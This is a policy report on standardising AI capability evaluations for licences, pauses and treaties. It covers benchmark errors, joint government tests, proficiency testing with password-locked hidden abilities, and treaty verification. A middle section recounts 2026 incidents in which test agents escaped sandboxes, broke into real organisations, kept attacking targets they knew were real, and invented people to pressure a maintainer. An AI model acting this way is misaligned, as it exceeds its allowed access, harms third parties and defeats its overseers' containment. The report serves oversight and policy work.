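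OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, then audited it too and withdrew the recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents supervised by a researcher found that 200 of the 731 public tasks were broken (27.4%), while human engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken. A separate audit in the LessWrong post *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. OpenAI's figure also includes tasks whose tests are too lenient, which may explain part of the difference.

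Mathematics problems proved no more reliable, even though they have definite answers. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems that expert mathematicians wrote and reviewed for the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI once estimated, from a second review of a random sample, that about 1 in 20 problems contained errors. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. A corrected version came out on 12 June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* says it addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

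If a licence depended on one of these scores, broken questions could change the outcome in either direction. Suppose the threshold were 75% on SWE-bench Pro, and 30% of the tasks rejected every correct solution. A perfect programmer would score 70% and fall below the threshold. A regulator couldn't fix this by adding 30 points to every score, because lenient tests also let some incomplete solutions pass. Leading models rose from 23.3% to 80.3% on the public tasks in eight months, which would be hard to explain if every broken task were unsolvable.

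If the tests for about 16% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified reject sound solutions, a model that scores well above 84% has probably seen some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them included details from the software's later release notes.

The developer would also have a reason to report only one kind of error. If a high score meant restrictions, its lawyers would look for tests that accepted wrong answers and ask the regulator to remove them, but they would have no reason to report tests that rejected correct answers. If the regulator corrected only the errors that developers reported, scores would fall over time and dangerous models would look safer.

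Keeping the questions secret makes errors harder to find. Outsiders could audit SWE-bench because much of it is public, while Epoch AI has published only 12 FrontierMath problems. A regulator with a secret test would have to pay people outside the team that wrote it to solve the tasks and check the grader. It would also need to budget for replacing perhaps a third of the tasks.

### What happened when governments tested together

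The best evidence of how far official laboratories' results can differ comes from three joint tests run by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

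In the first joint testing exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on public benchmarks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Singapore got 89.9%, the UK 94.8% and the US 96.4%. The teams met weekly and shared their code and transcripts to find out why their scores differed. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* traces the differences to the programs that extracted the final answer from the model's text and to limits on how much the model could write. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

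On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the results differed because the teams made different choices about elicitation:

| Institute | Approach | Score |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Basic instructions, no examples | 73.3 |
| Singapore | Basic instructions, four examples | 77.5 |
| US | Detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning | 82.7 |

The UK reported a margin of error of 0.4 points and the US reported 0.3, but their scores differed by 9.4 points. The margins covered random variation but not the effect of the instructions. If a treaty had set its limit at 78, two of the three institutes would have found the model compliant.

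The second exercise tested whether two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, handled harmful requests safely in ten languages. An AI judge marked the answers, and people who knew the languages checked its work. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the judge and the humans disagreed on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. Often the model had begun with a warning and then helped anyway, and the judge had marked the answer as safe because of the warning.

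The legal meaning of some questions also varied by country. One request about T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land* was supposed to test respect for copyright, but the Canadian team pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. States writing a test of "illegal" behaviour would first have to agree whose law applies.

The third exercise, published in July 2025, covered AI agents, which use tools and take several steps on their own. One part tested two models for fraud and leaks of private information, and used two others as judges. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, found that one judge disagreed with humans in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. The judges were usually more lenient than the humans, although both were stricter in Mandarin.

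For the other part, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open-weight models on two public sets of capture-the-flag tasks. They began with a common set-up and then changed one setting at a time. Rewording the instructions or removing one tool made no significant difference. Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, lowered one model's success rate but not the other's. A standard temperature would therefore have affected the two models unequally.

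Faults in the test environment may have mattered more. A keyword search found signs of them, such as missing files or failed connections, in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. In one task, four of ten attempts failed because the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py". Seah and colleagues think more capable models could probably have worked around many of these faults. But an inspector who saw only the final scores would have taken the resulting failures as evidence that the models lacked ability.

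### What a standard could fix

These cases show that "the same test" can refer to several separate things, and a regulator could standardise some without the others:

| Part | What a standard could fix | What can go wrong without one |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | The exact questions, or their subject, difficulty and error checks | About 30% of SWE-bench Pro is broken |
| Harness | Tools, memory and handling of past reasoning | Astra scores 62.7% or 99.9% |
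| Elicitation effort | Minimum budget, time and methods | The UK gets 73.3 and the US 82.7 |
| Attempts | The number per task, and how many must succeed | A model that succeeds half the time scores 50% on average, but almost 100% if one success in ten is enough |
| Grading | How to extract and mark answers, and how often humans check | Singapore's score rises from 89.9% to 96.2% after debugging |
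| Reporting | Settings, versions, transcripts and discarded runs | Readers compare scores from different harnesses |
| Competence | Training and testing of the evaluators | A weak evaluator reports that a model is safe |

Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science agreed their first guidance in July 2026. The Network's *Best Practice* (2026) separates how a model produces its answers from how the tester marks them. Marking should always be comparable, but the prompts and settings can vary if the tester wants to know the best each model can do, because a prompt that suits one model may not suit another.

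A licence test for dangerous abilities has this aim, so its standard should set a minimum level of elicitation and let testers do more, including using better methods of their own. For example, it could require every evaluator to spend at least a stated budget, try the developer's recommended harness and make at least ten attempts per task.

A tester who keeps adjusting the prompts to improve elicitation can end up fitting them to the particular questions. The Network therefore recommends splitting the questions into separate groups. As a rule of thumb, the tester explores with two to five questions, adjusts the set-up on 70% to 80% of the rest, and uses the remaining 20% to 30% only for the final score. In a small test, this leaves few questions to score. FrontierMath's hardest tier has 43 problems, so only about 9 to 13 would count towards the result, and each would be worth roughly 8 to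 11 percentage points. A regulator might do better to adjust the set-up on public tasks of the same kind and save all its secret ones for the official run.

### Should the test stay the same?

With a fixed test, a regulator can compare this year's models with last year's and treat every developer alike. But the questions leak, developers learn what to expect, and models improve until they can answer nearly all of them. Changing the test deals with leaks and gaming, but a developer that fails can complain that a rival passed an easier version earlier.

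METR's suite of software tasks shows how a test can become less reliable as models improve, even if nobody cheats. Only 5 of its 228 tasks would take a skilled human 16 hours or longer. Once a model can do almost all the shorter tasks, any estimate of its time horizon depends on those five, and each success or failure moves the success rate on them by 20 percentage points. METR therefore distrusts measurements above 16 hours.

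METR's suite would still have plenty of tasks above and below the threshold if a law applied to models with a time horizon of more than four hours, but it would be nearly useless for a threshold of 40 hours. A regulator should therefore choose the threshold first and then make sure that the test has enough tasks near it. This gets expensive for long tasks, since timing three people on a single 40-hour task takes three working weeks of skilled labour.

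A regulator can link an old version of a test to a new one by running the same reference models on both. Suppose an open-weight model scores 60% on last year's version and 45% on this year's, with the same harness and budget. The model hasn't changed, so the new version is probably harder, and the regulator should lower the threshold. It would need several reference models to judge by how much, because a single model might just be weak at the new topics. This method works poorly for the hardest tasks, because if every reference model fails all of them, the regulator can't tell from the scores whether the new tasks are harder than the old ones.

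Carrying over some secret tasks from one version to the next would help at the top of the range, though each reuse increases the risk that they leak. The regulator could use one version for all applications in a given year, keep a quarter of the tasks for the next version and then publish the rest. Developers could check the published tasks for errors, and a refused applicant could see how the regulator had tested its model.

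### What the standards bodies are writing

In the United States, CAISI has drafted practices for automated benchmark evaluations. NIST said in February 2026 that it had recently released the draft for public comment. The draft covers how testers should define what they are measuring, design a protocol and record the results. The Network's guidance builds on this draft and adds more on elicitation.

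Both documents are voluntary, and the Network's guidance leaves out much of what a regulator would want to test. It excludes red teaming, propensity evaluations, AI agents and studies of how much a model helps a human with a dangerous task. It also doesn't cover how to build a new test or interpret the results. So it applies, for example, to a set of biology questions but only partly to "The Last Ones", and it doesn't explain how a regulator could use Petri's judgements of a model's behaviour. The Network's members will now pay particular attention to agents, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

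UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that the Network's meeting in San Diego reached no agreement on how flexible a reporting template should be, what information evaluators should share, or how to test a whole AI system rather than a model alone. Canada's institute has since argued that evaluators should share as much as possible, except details that would help people build weapons, attack computer networks or get round safeguards.

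The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have a joint committee on AI. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation manages its AI work. A company can be certified under it without anyone measuring how dangerous its models are. The committee has also begun a series on testing AI, ISO/IEC 42119. An older standard, ISO/IEC 17025, may be more useful to a regulator in the short term. It sets out what any testing laboratory needs, including trained staff, validated methods, good records and impartiality.

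In Europe, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards to support the AI Act. The European Commission's original request, in 2023, covered "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and did not ask for tests of general-purpose models. For those models, the Code of Practice serves as a substitute until a European standard exists. The Network's guidance notes that the Code requires evaluations to show internal validity (the test supports its own conclusion), external validity (the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility (someone else can repeat the test). A developer and a regulator could agree on all three principles and still choose harnesses that gave very different scores.

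### How chemical weapons inspectors standardise laboratories

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sets standards for the laboratories that analyse its inspectors' samples, and for what counts as proof that a chemical is present. It can't base its inspections on a fixed list of questions, because it doesn't know in advance what its inspectors will bring back from a site.

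A laboratory that wants to analyse these samples needs accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025 and has to do well in the OPCW's twice-yearly proficiency tests. The organisers add small amounts of relevant chemicals to samples such as soil or water, without telling the laboratories which chemicals they used. Each laboratory has 15 days to report what it found, and must support every identification with at least two different techniques. A laboratory that reports a chemical that isn't there fails the test. To keep its designation, a laboratory needs at least two As and a B in its last three tests.

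When inspectors send a sample away for analysis, the Chemical Weapons Convention requires at least two designated laboratories to examine it. Laboratories in the United States, Russia and China have all been designated. A state that distrusts one laboratory can look at another's findings, knowing that both have passed the same tests.

A regulator could test AI evaluators in a similar way. An organiser would take several open-weight models and train some of them to hide an ability, for example by showing it only when the prompt contains a password. It would then send all the models to each evaluator without saying which had been altered. Suppose each test includes five hidden abilities, and an evaluator has to find all of them in three tests in a row to pass. An evaluator that finds each ability 80% of the time would have about a 3.5% chance of passing, compared with 86% for one that finds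 each 99% of the time.

Proficiency tests would measure evaluators' competence directly, which a shared harness can't do. They would also expose evaluators who don't try very hard, whether because they lack skill or because they want to please the developer. But an evaluator might try harder in a proficiency test than in ordinary work, so the organiser should sometimes disguise the test as a normal assignment.

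The comparison is limited because a model, unlike a nerve agent, may change its behaviour when it is tested, and the signs that evaluators look for may be different next year. Abilities that researchers have hidden on purpose may also be easier to find than those a model has acquired in training. Evaluators could pass by learning how the organiser usually hides abilities, so the organiser would have to keep inventing new methods. Even then, a pass would show only that the evaluator can find the kinds of hidden ability in the test.

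The rule about using two laboratories also needs to change. If two chemists disagree about whether a sample contains sarin, at least one of them has made a mistake, but two AI evaluators who report success rates of 10% and 60% may both have worked correctly with different harnesses. For a dangerous ability, the regulator should usually rely on the higher figure, once someone has checked the transcripts for cheating and grading errors.

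### The case against standardising too early

A sensible standard could quickly become wrong. In the Network's third joint test, Seah and colleagues found that neither model tested gained much from a budget above 1 million tokens per attempt. A committee writing a standard in July 2025 could reasonably have set the limit at 2.5 million. Yet at that limit, GPT-5.5 could not reliably solve an AISI cyber task that it solved every time without a cap.

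Recommended benchmarks can go out of date quickly. Any law or contract that had followed OpenAI's advice to adopt SWE-bench Pro would have needed amending once OpenAI withdrew that advice. Standards committees work slowly. CEN and CENELEC, for example, missed their original 2025 deadline for the AI Act standards.

A standard can also lead developers to put less effort into testing. If the law treats a low score on the official harness as proof of compliance, a developer has little reason to look for a better harness, and a reason not to tell anyone if it finds one. A committee will also find it easier to agree on questions that a computer can mark, and the Network's guidance warns that automated scoring can favour what is easy to score over what the tester wants to know.

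These objections apply mostly to fixed tasks, harnesses and budgets. A rule that evaluators must report their token budget will still be useful when the right budget is 100 times larger. The same goes for rules about keeping transcripts, labelling versions and having humans check a sample of an AI judge's decisions. Governments could adopt these rules now with little downside, and they would have better evidence for deciding which harnesses and budgets to require later. Proficiency tests could also start soon, since passing one doesn't commit an evaluator to a particular method.

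### What a licence, a pause and a treaty would need

A *licence* needs only moderate standardisation, because one regulator decides every case and can correct its own methods. The statute could require qualified evaluators, full reporting and a minimum elicitation effort, and leave the details to guidance that the regulator revises every year. All applicants in a given year should face the same grading rules and tasks of similar difficulty, or a court may find the process unfair. Each model should run in a common harness for comparison and in the best available harness for the decision. The regulator would have to announce beforehand that it will act on the higher score.

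For a *pause*, how standardised the tools must be depends on what the participants have agreed to stop. If the limit is a compute threshold, they mainly need a common way to count operations. If the limit is a level of ability, they should freeze one version of the test at the start, including its harness and budget, because a change halfway through could alter which models the pause covers. Freezing a test is less risky for a pause than for a licence, because a pause that works slows the improvement of models, so the test goes out of date more slowly. But people may still find better ways to use existing models, so the participants should set a date for reviewing the harness.

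A treaty would need the most agreement in advance, because no regulator could settle a dispute about method afterwards. The parties would have to agree on the grading, the number of attempts, the minimum effort, evaluators' qualifications and what to do when results conflict. They could keep their own tasks secret if they agreed on the subjects and difficulty. The Network's guidance would be a useful draft, but China is not a member and had no part in agreeing it.

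Rival states would also find it harder to correct mistakes. Three friendly governments, using a public model and public questions, initially got school mathematics scores more than six points apart, and could explain the gap only by reading one another's code and transcripts. They could not have done this if the test had run in a sealed environment that released a single number. States would therefore have to debug the procedure before the first real inspection. They could run all of it on open-weight models with harmless public tasks, share every transcript, and correct the set-up until their laboratories consistently got nearly the same scores.

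## What would a government need to run the tests safely itself?

Inspect is free, so any government can use the same testing software as AISI. But capability tests often run a powerful model with its safeguards off, so a government would also need a safe place to run them. In 2026, even very experienced testers failed to contain the models they were testing. The government would also need secret test questions, skilled staff and computers.

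### Tests that reached real systems

The Hugging Face break-in in July began as an internal OpenAI cyber test in which the models were supposed to have no internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an unreleased research model was mainly responsible. Its agents exploited previously unknown flaws in software that the test machines shared, reached the internet and passed messages to one another. They were mostly looking for answers to their test. They entered Hugging Face's systems and also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

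OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier signs, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. In late May, one team saw an agent get onto the internet, and on 4 July, heavy agent activity knocked out an internal service. The leaders who handled the outage didn't realise what the agents were doing, so OpenAI repaired the service and restarted the tests.

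Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own cyber test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). All six happened in or through a test environment belonging to Irregular, a security company that tests models for several developers. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

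In the most serious case, a fictional target company had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and got into a database with several hundred rows of its data. In all four runs it recognised that the system was real and carried on. In a different test, a newer research model stopped once it realised its target was real. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had noticed the intrusion. By September, a much larger search had raised the number of incidents to four, all involving the same contractor, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

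Irregular's tests also let OpenAI, Meta and Google models onto the internet. Meta's Muse Spark exploited a weakness in another company's systems, according to a Meta statement quoted by Willison (2026). Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. Google confirmed this only in September, after the Wall Street Journal found out. Google said it had no need to announce the incident because Gemini had stopped itself before doing further damage, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

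AISI deliberately gave agents internet access so they could download tools, as a real attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cyber challenge with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. One agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

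Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The activity began on 25 July, and AISI's general security monitoring detected it on 28 July. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

The testers have since made or promised these changes:

| Tester | What was missing | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its monitors, which read models' reasoning, weren't running on these tests | More isolated machines; compulsory monitoring for its more capable models; staff should pause a run if they can't dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes |
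| Anthropic | Nobody had checked every route to the internet or watched the logs live | Paused outside cyber tests for several weeks; expanded monitoring; set requirements for outside testers |
| Irregular | Internet access was on by mistake, and a check on the fictional company's name missed the real one | More manual review; an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment |
| AISI | Nobody had told the agents how they could use the internet, and no monitoring was designed for the test | Tighter network controls; live monitoring; checks that tasks are solvable |

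Irregular also cut off all internet access until it has a new process, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). CyberScoop's *Irregular says 'human oversight' responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* notes that the company gave few details of its fixes.

### Why a good test is hard to contain

Keeping models off the internet can take more than the "basic control measures" that Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy described to Semafor. His description fits Irregular's mistake, but OpenAI tried to isolate its machines and failed, and some features that make a test informative also make it dangerous.

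Testing a model without safeguards is less safe, but a regulator would learn more about what the model can do. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during the same test could drop more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and harness it uses in ChatGPT.

Hard tasks create another risk. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had solved before the incident. Those 198 were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. At AISI, errors in the instructions led some agents to believe that they couldn't solve the task without going beyond its intended scope. Broken tasks are common in benchmarks, so a regulator would have to treat them as a safety hazard as well as a source of wrong scores.

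Clearer instructions help, but they can't replace network controls. In follow-up tests, AISI found that Mythos 5 continued attacking even after being told repeatedly that its targets were real people with no connection to the test. When Anthropic restarted the model from one point in the original transcript, it began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models, as Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

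Live monitoring is also difficult because a model doing its job in a cyber test looks like an attacker. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that most existing alarms flag the permitted attacks too. It puts the incidents at fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the company's advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. However, Irregular runs at least thousands of simulations before a model's release, often within 48 to 72 hours. If 1 run in 10,000 goes wrong, 5,000 runs have a 39% chance of producing at least one incident.

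### What a regulator would have to answer for

A regulator that demanded a model, switched off its safeguards and let it attack a hospital would have nobody else to blame, whereas Meta could blame Irregular for its incident. The hospital would expect compensation, and the developer would point out that it had been forced to hand over the model. The law should therefore specify in advance who compensates victims, and require the regulator to have insurance or a public fund to pay them.

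An accident would also damage the regulator's authority. The European Commission has been questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that escaped from tests, and it would find this harder if an agent escaped from one of its own tests.

Testing might then stop temporarily. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the July incident and could not resume most of its testing until around 1 October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A two-month pause would use up the NSA's whole review period under the proposed American AI Security Act, and the developer could then release the model unreviewed.

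Developers can currently refuse access to a careless tester. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes asking every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of practices. OpenAI (2026) is reviewing when it should agree to internet access, and what monitoring and stopping rules it should expect. A regulator with a legal right to the model wouldn't need the developer's approval, so another body, perhaps a national cyber-security agency, should check the regulator's precautions. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) supported AISI's improvements, although AISI did not need its permission to resume.

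### Keeping the questions secret

A test of whether a model can help with a biological weapon needs a marking guide, and the guide may be more dangerous than the questions because it contains the right answers. A cyber test can contain working attacks on software that companies still use. Test designers can avoid some of the danger by asking about related but safer knowledge. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, published in 2024, does this with multiple-choice questions, with the most sensitive ones removed. But a high score on such a test doesn't show that the model knows the dangerous parts.

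The models being tested can leak the material too. During the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol agents copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. Outsiders may also try to steal it. The attackers who probed METR's systems in May tried to reach its internal data, according to METR (2026).

Even a test result can help an attacker, because it shows which model to use or steal and what kind of network to attack. But publishing results also helps defenders. Help Net Security reports that when AISI announced that two OpenAI models had beaten its hardest cyber range, the NCSC told British organisations to revisit their risk assessments. One compromise is to warn the affected companies before publishing. AISI told GitHub, which hosts the targeted software project, about the July incident before it published its report, and the two worked together to remove what the agents had left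 behind.

Classified testing keeps most of the procedure secret. The testers hold security clearances, the questions stay on government computers with no link to public networks, and only an approved summary is released. But the questions still have to be given to the model. If the developer installs the model's weights on the government's computers, it has to trust the government to keep them secure. If the government sends its questions to the developer's servers, the developer may be able to read them, unless both sides use the protected hardware described earlier.

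The US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, has tested Anthropic's models in a classified setting since 2024. It also gave the company a list of signs that a conversation about nuclear technology is dangerous, which Anthropic used to build a filter. In August 2025, Anthropic said the filter was 96% accurate in early tests. This is a sensible way to use secret knowledge, since the company gets a working safeguard without seeing the weapons information behind it. But most researchers can't check whether the list covers the right dangers.

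That lack of scrutiny is the main drawback of secrecy. A developer might have to withdraw a model because of a test its own engineers weren't allowed to read, and a court would need a closed hearing to decide whether the test was fair.

A government could give some outside experts clearances so that they can check a classified test for errors. It could also publish the harness, budget, number of attempts and a few harmless sample tasks. Most cyber tasks probably don't need to be classified. Ordinary confidentiality is enough to keep answers out of training data, and it lets the government use many more testers.

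### Money, staff and upkeep

Running a model is often the cheap part of testing, but it can be slow. GPT-6 Astra's median run on AISI's hardest range cost $429 and took 42.6 hours. Ten such runs would cost about $4,300 and, done one after another, would occupy a single copy of the range for almost 18 days, more than half of a 30-day review. A government that needed results sooner would have to run several copies at once, with people watching them day and night.

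A regulator that ran 5,000 simulations at $429 each would spend about $2.1 million on one model, although most tests are much shorter than these simulations. It would also need its own powerful chips for any model whose weights it had to host, including in classified tests.

A government would also need people to build and maintain the tests. AISI needed an outside security company and help from the NCSC to build its hardest range. Maintenance is ongoing because someone can at any time register a real website under the name of a fictional company used in a test. Irregular now wants to recheck such names before each run.

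Early budgets show how differently governments began:

- The UK set aside £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became AISI.
- The US Congress allowed NIST up to $10 million in 2024 to set up the institute that is now CAISI.
- The European Commission planned in 2024 for more than 140 people at the AI Office, but these included lawyers, economists and administrators.

These figures are two or three years old and don't show what each body spends on testing today. But the roughly $71 million that METR recently raised is seven times what Congress first allowed for CAISI's predecessor. Hiring is expensive in related fields too. In November 2026, Senate appropriators proposed more than $60 million to fill critical positions at the US cyber-defence agency, CISA, according to MeriTalk.

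### Government staff or outside evaluators?

Representative Gottheimer argues that outside evaluators lack the capacity and clearances to replace a government review. His argument is strongest for nuclear and biological weapons, where the best questions may depend on secrets. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs similarly told Global Security Mag that METR's six people at Anthropic can't audit a leading AI company and will spend most of their time just keeping up with its documents. A government team of the same size would have the same problem.

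The opposing argument is that governments can't match private evaluators' skill. AI companies pay far more than a civil service can, and security clearances often exclude foreigners, which shrinks the pool of candidates further. Yet AISI wrote the software that much of the field uses, and Anthropic says that testing by AISI and CAISI has "materially improved the security of our systems". Anthropic has reason to be polite about government bodies, but it wasn't obliged to work with them. The containment failures of 2026 happened at a developer, a contractor and a government institute, so they don't show that any one kind of organisation is safer.

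Governments could combine the two by accrediting private evaluators, setting their work and checking it. Britain already does something similar in computer security. Under its CHECK scheme, the NCSC approves private companies to test the defences of government systems, and their testers need security clearance. For AI, accredited evaluators could do most of the ordinary testing, while a smaller government team writes the secret tasks, runs the classified tests and repeats a sample of the evaluators' work.

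Accreditation should cover containment as well as testing skill. Before a risky test, someone outside the testing team should look for every route to the internet and confirm that each task can be solved by permitted means. During the test, someone with the power to stop it should be on duty.

Evaluators should also have to report every incident to the regulator by a fixed deadline. AISI discovered its incident on 28 July but told OpenAI only on 3 August. Irregular told the developers about its problem in late July, about two months after Gemini's break-ins. Irregular has since described the cases as one underlying issue, not separate incidents. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". The regulator should require a count of the affected runs and organisations, so that the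 reported scale doesn't depend on how the evaluator defines an incident.

Relying on a few accredited evaluators would create a new weakness. Irregular worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, so its mistake affected all four. If a regulator had suspended Irregular's accreditation, all four would have lost a tester at once. A government would need at least two accredited evaluators for each kind of test, and enough skilled staff of its own to take over an urgent test.

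## What part could the tests play in verifying a pause or a treaty?

Even the best government laboratory can test only the models it has access to. A developer that wants a licence has to hand its model over, but a state that breaks a pause will probably do so with a model it never declares. Better tests help little when access is unlikely. Suppose inspectors have a 10% chance of getting access to a forbidden model, and their tests correctly identify it 80% of the time. Their chance of catching the violation is then 8%. A perfect test would raise it only to 10%, while doubling the chance of access would raise it to 16%.

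Most treaty designs therefore focus on what a secret project would need. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive and come from only a few manufacturers. Inspectors can count chips, visit data centres and measure electricity use without knowing what any model can do. The main limit is usually a compute threshold, because inspectors can compare it with the number of chips at a site and how long they ran.

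### MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI has drafted a whole treaty on this basis. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China, with these rules for training:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, the coalition bans training.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer needs approval and inspectors monitor the run.
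- Below 10²², the developer needs no permission.

The ban would start at a hundredth of the FRONTIER Act's computation threshold. It would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, which took an estimated 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much computation it takes to train a dangerous model, and they think setting the limit too high would be much worse than setting it too low.

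The coalition would locate existing AI chips and track new ones from the factory. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and is busy half the time, 16 chips would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ operations. A hidden site with 1,000 chips would need only 23 days. Inspectors who found such a site after a few months would be too late to stop the run, so the coalition has to find the chips before a run starts.

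At monitored sites, inspectors would first check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. They would also check that permitted training used only approved methods, since a new algorithm would be a sign of forbidden research.

The main components of this plan are chip controls, research restrictions, export controls and enforcement, not model evaluations. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear, so governments have to stop development before anyone trains a model that has it. Once such a model exists, governments would have to control its use as well as the training of new models, which would be more invasive. A capability test can confirm that a model is dangerous only after someone has trained it.

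### Six layers of checking

Baker and colleagues divide verification into checks on the computing that a state declares and a search for computing that it doesn't. For declared computing, inspectors have to confirm that the models came from the process the host describes and that they have the properties the rules require. To rule out undeclared computing, inspectors have to account for all the computing at known data centres and make sure there are no hidden data centres. Evaluations help with only one of these four tasks, checking the properties of declared models.

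To cover all four, Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. They believe that each one, if fully built, could verify compliance on its own:

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep traces of their work for confidential analysis | States may not trust the suppliers, and may have to replace insecure chips |
| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides intercept data between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
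| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices help estimate the total computation, while secure chips re-run some of the declared work | Technical problems remain unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations confidentially | Accomplices may be few and loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what employees tell them | Some employees may lie convincingly |
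| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted communications | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

The last three could start soonest because they need no new technology. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get round the hardware layers until engineers make substantial progress.

Small measurement errors matter at this scale. If sensors could estimate a data centre's total computation only to within 5%, the operator of a site with 100,000 H100s could hide the work of 5,000 of them. On the same assumptions as before, those 5,000 chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in less than five days.

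Baker and colleagues designed their system for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Even 2,000 H100s running for two months would perform about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, five times MIRI's limit. A run just over that limit could therefore be too small for the system to catch. States might have to choose between keeping a strict limit they can't fully verify and raising it to a level they can verify.

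### What a test could add to four rules

*A cap on training compute* gets the least direct help from tests, because a model's score doesn't show how much computation was used to train it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. A model trained with three times the declared computation could therefore score about the same as one trained with the declared amount and methods a year newer. A surprisingly high score would at most give inspectors a reason to examine the training records.

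*A ban on a named capability* depends almost entirely on tests. It might cover models that can copy themselves to other computers without help or carry out a certain kind of cyberattack. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, sees an advantage in targeting the danger itself rather than using computation as a stand-in. But he points out that nobody has defined levels of ability in a way that would withstand deliberate gaming. States may also disagree about which abilities are too valuable to restrict.

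A capability ban would work better as an addition to a compute cap than as a replacement for one. Inspectors could test every declared model, and any model that completed an agreed cyber range would have to stop running, even if its training had stayed under the cap. If a model failed the range, the cap would still apply, so the parties would not have to treat the failure as proof that it was safe.

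*A halt to certain research* is hard to check with tests because researchers can develop an important idea long before they use it in a large model. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 mechanisms that might help. He cites a finding that researchers developed about half of the algorithmic innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. A secret project would have more trouble later, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and it would need more chips to find out which.

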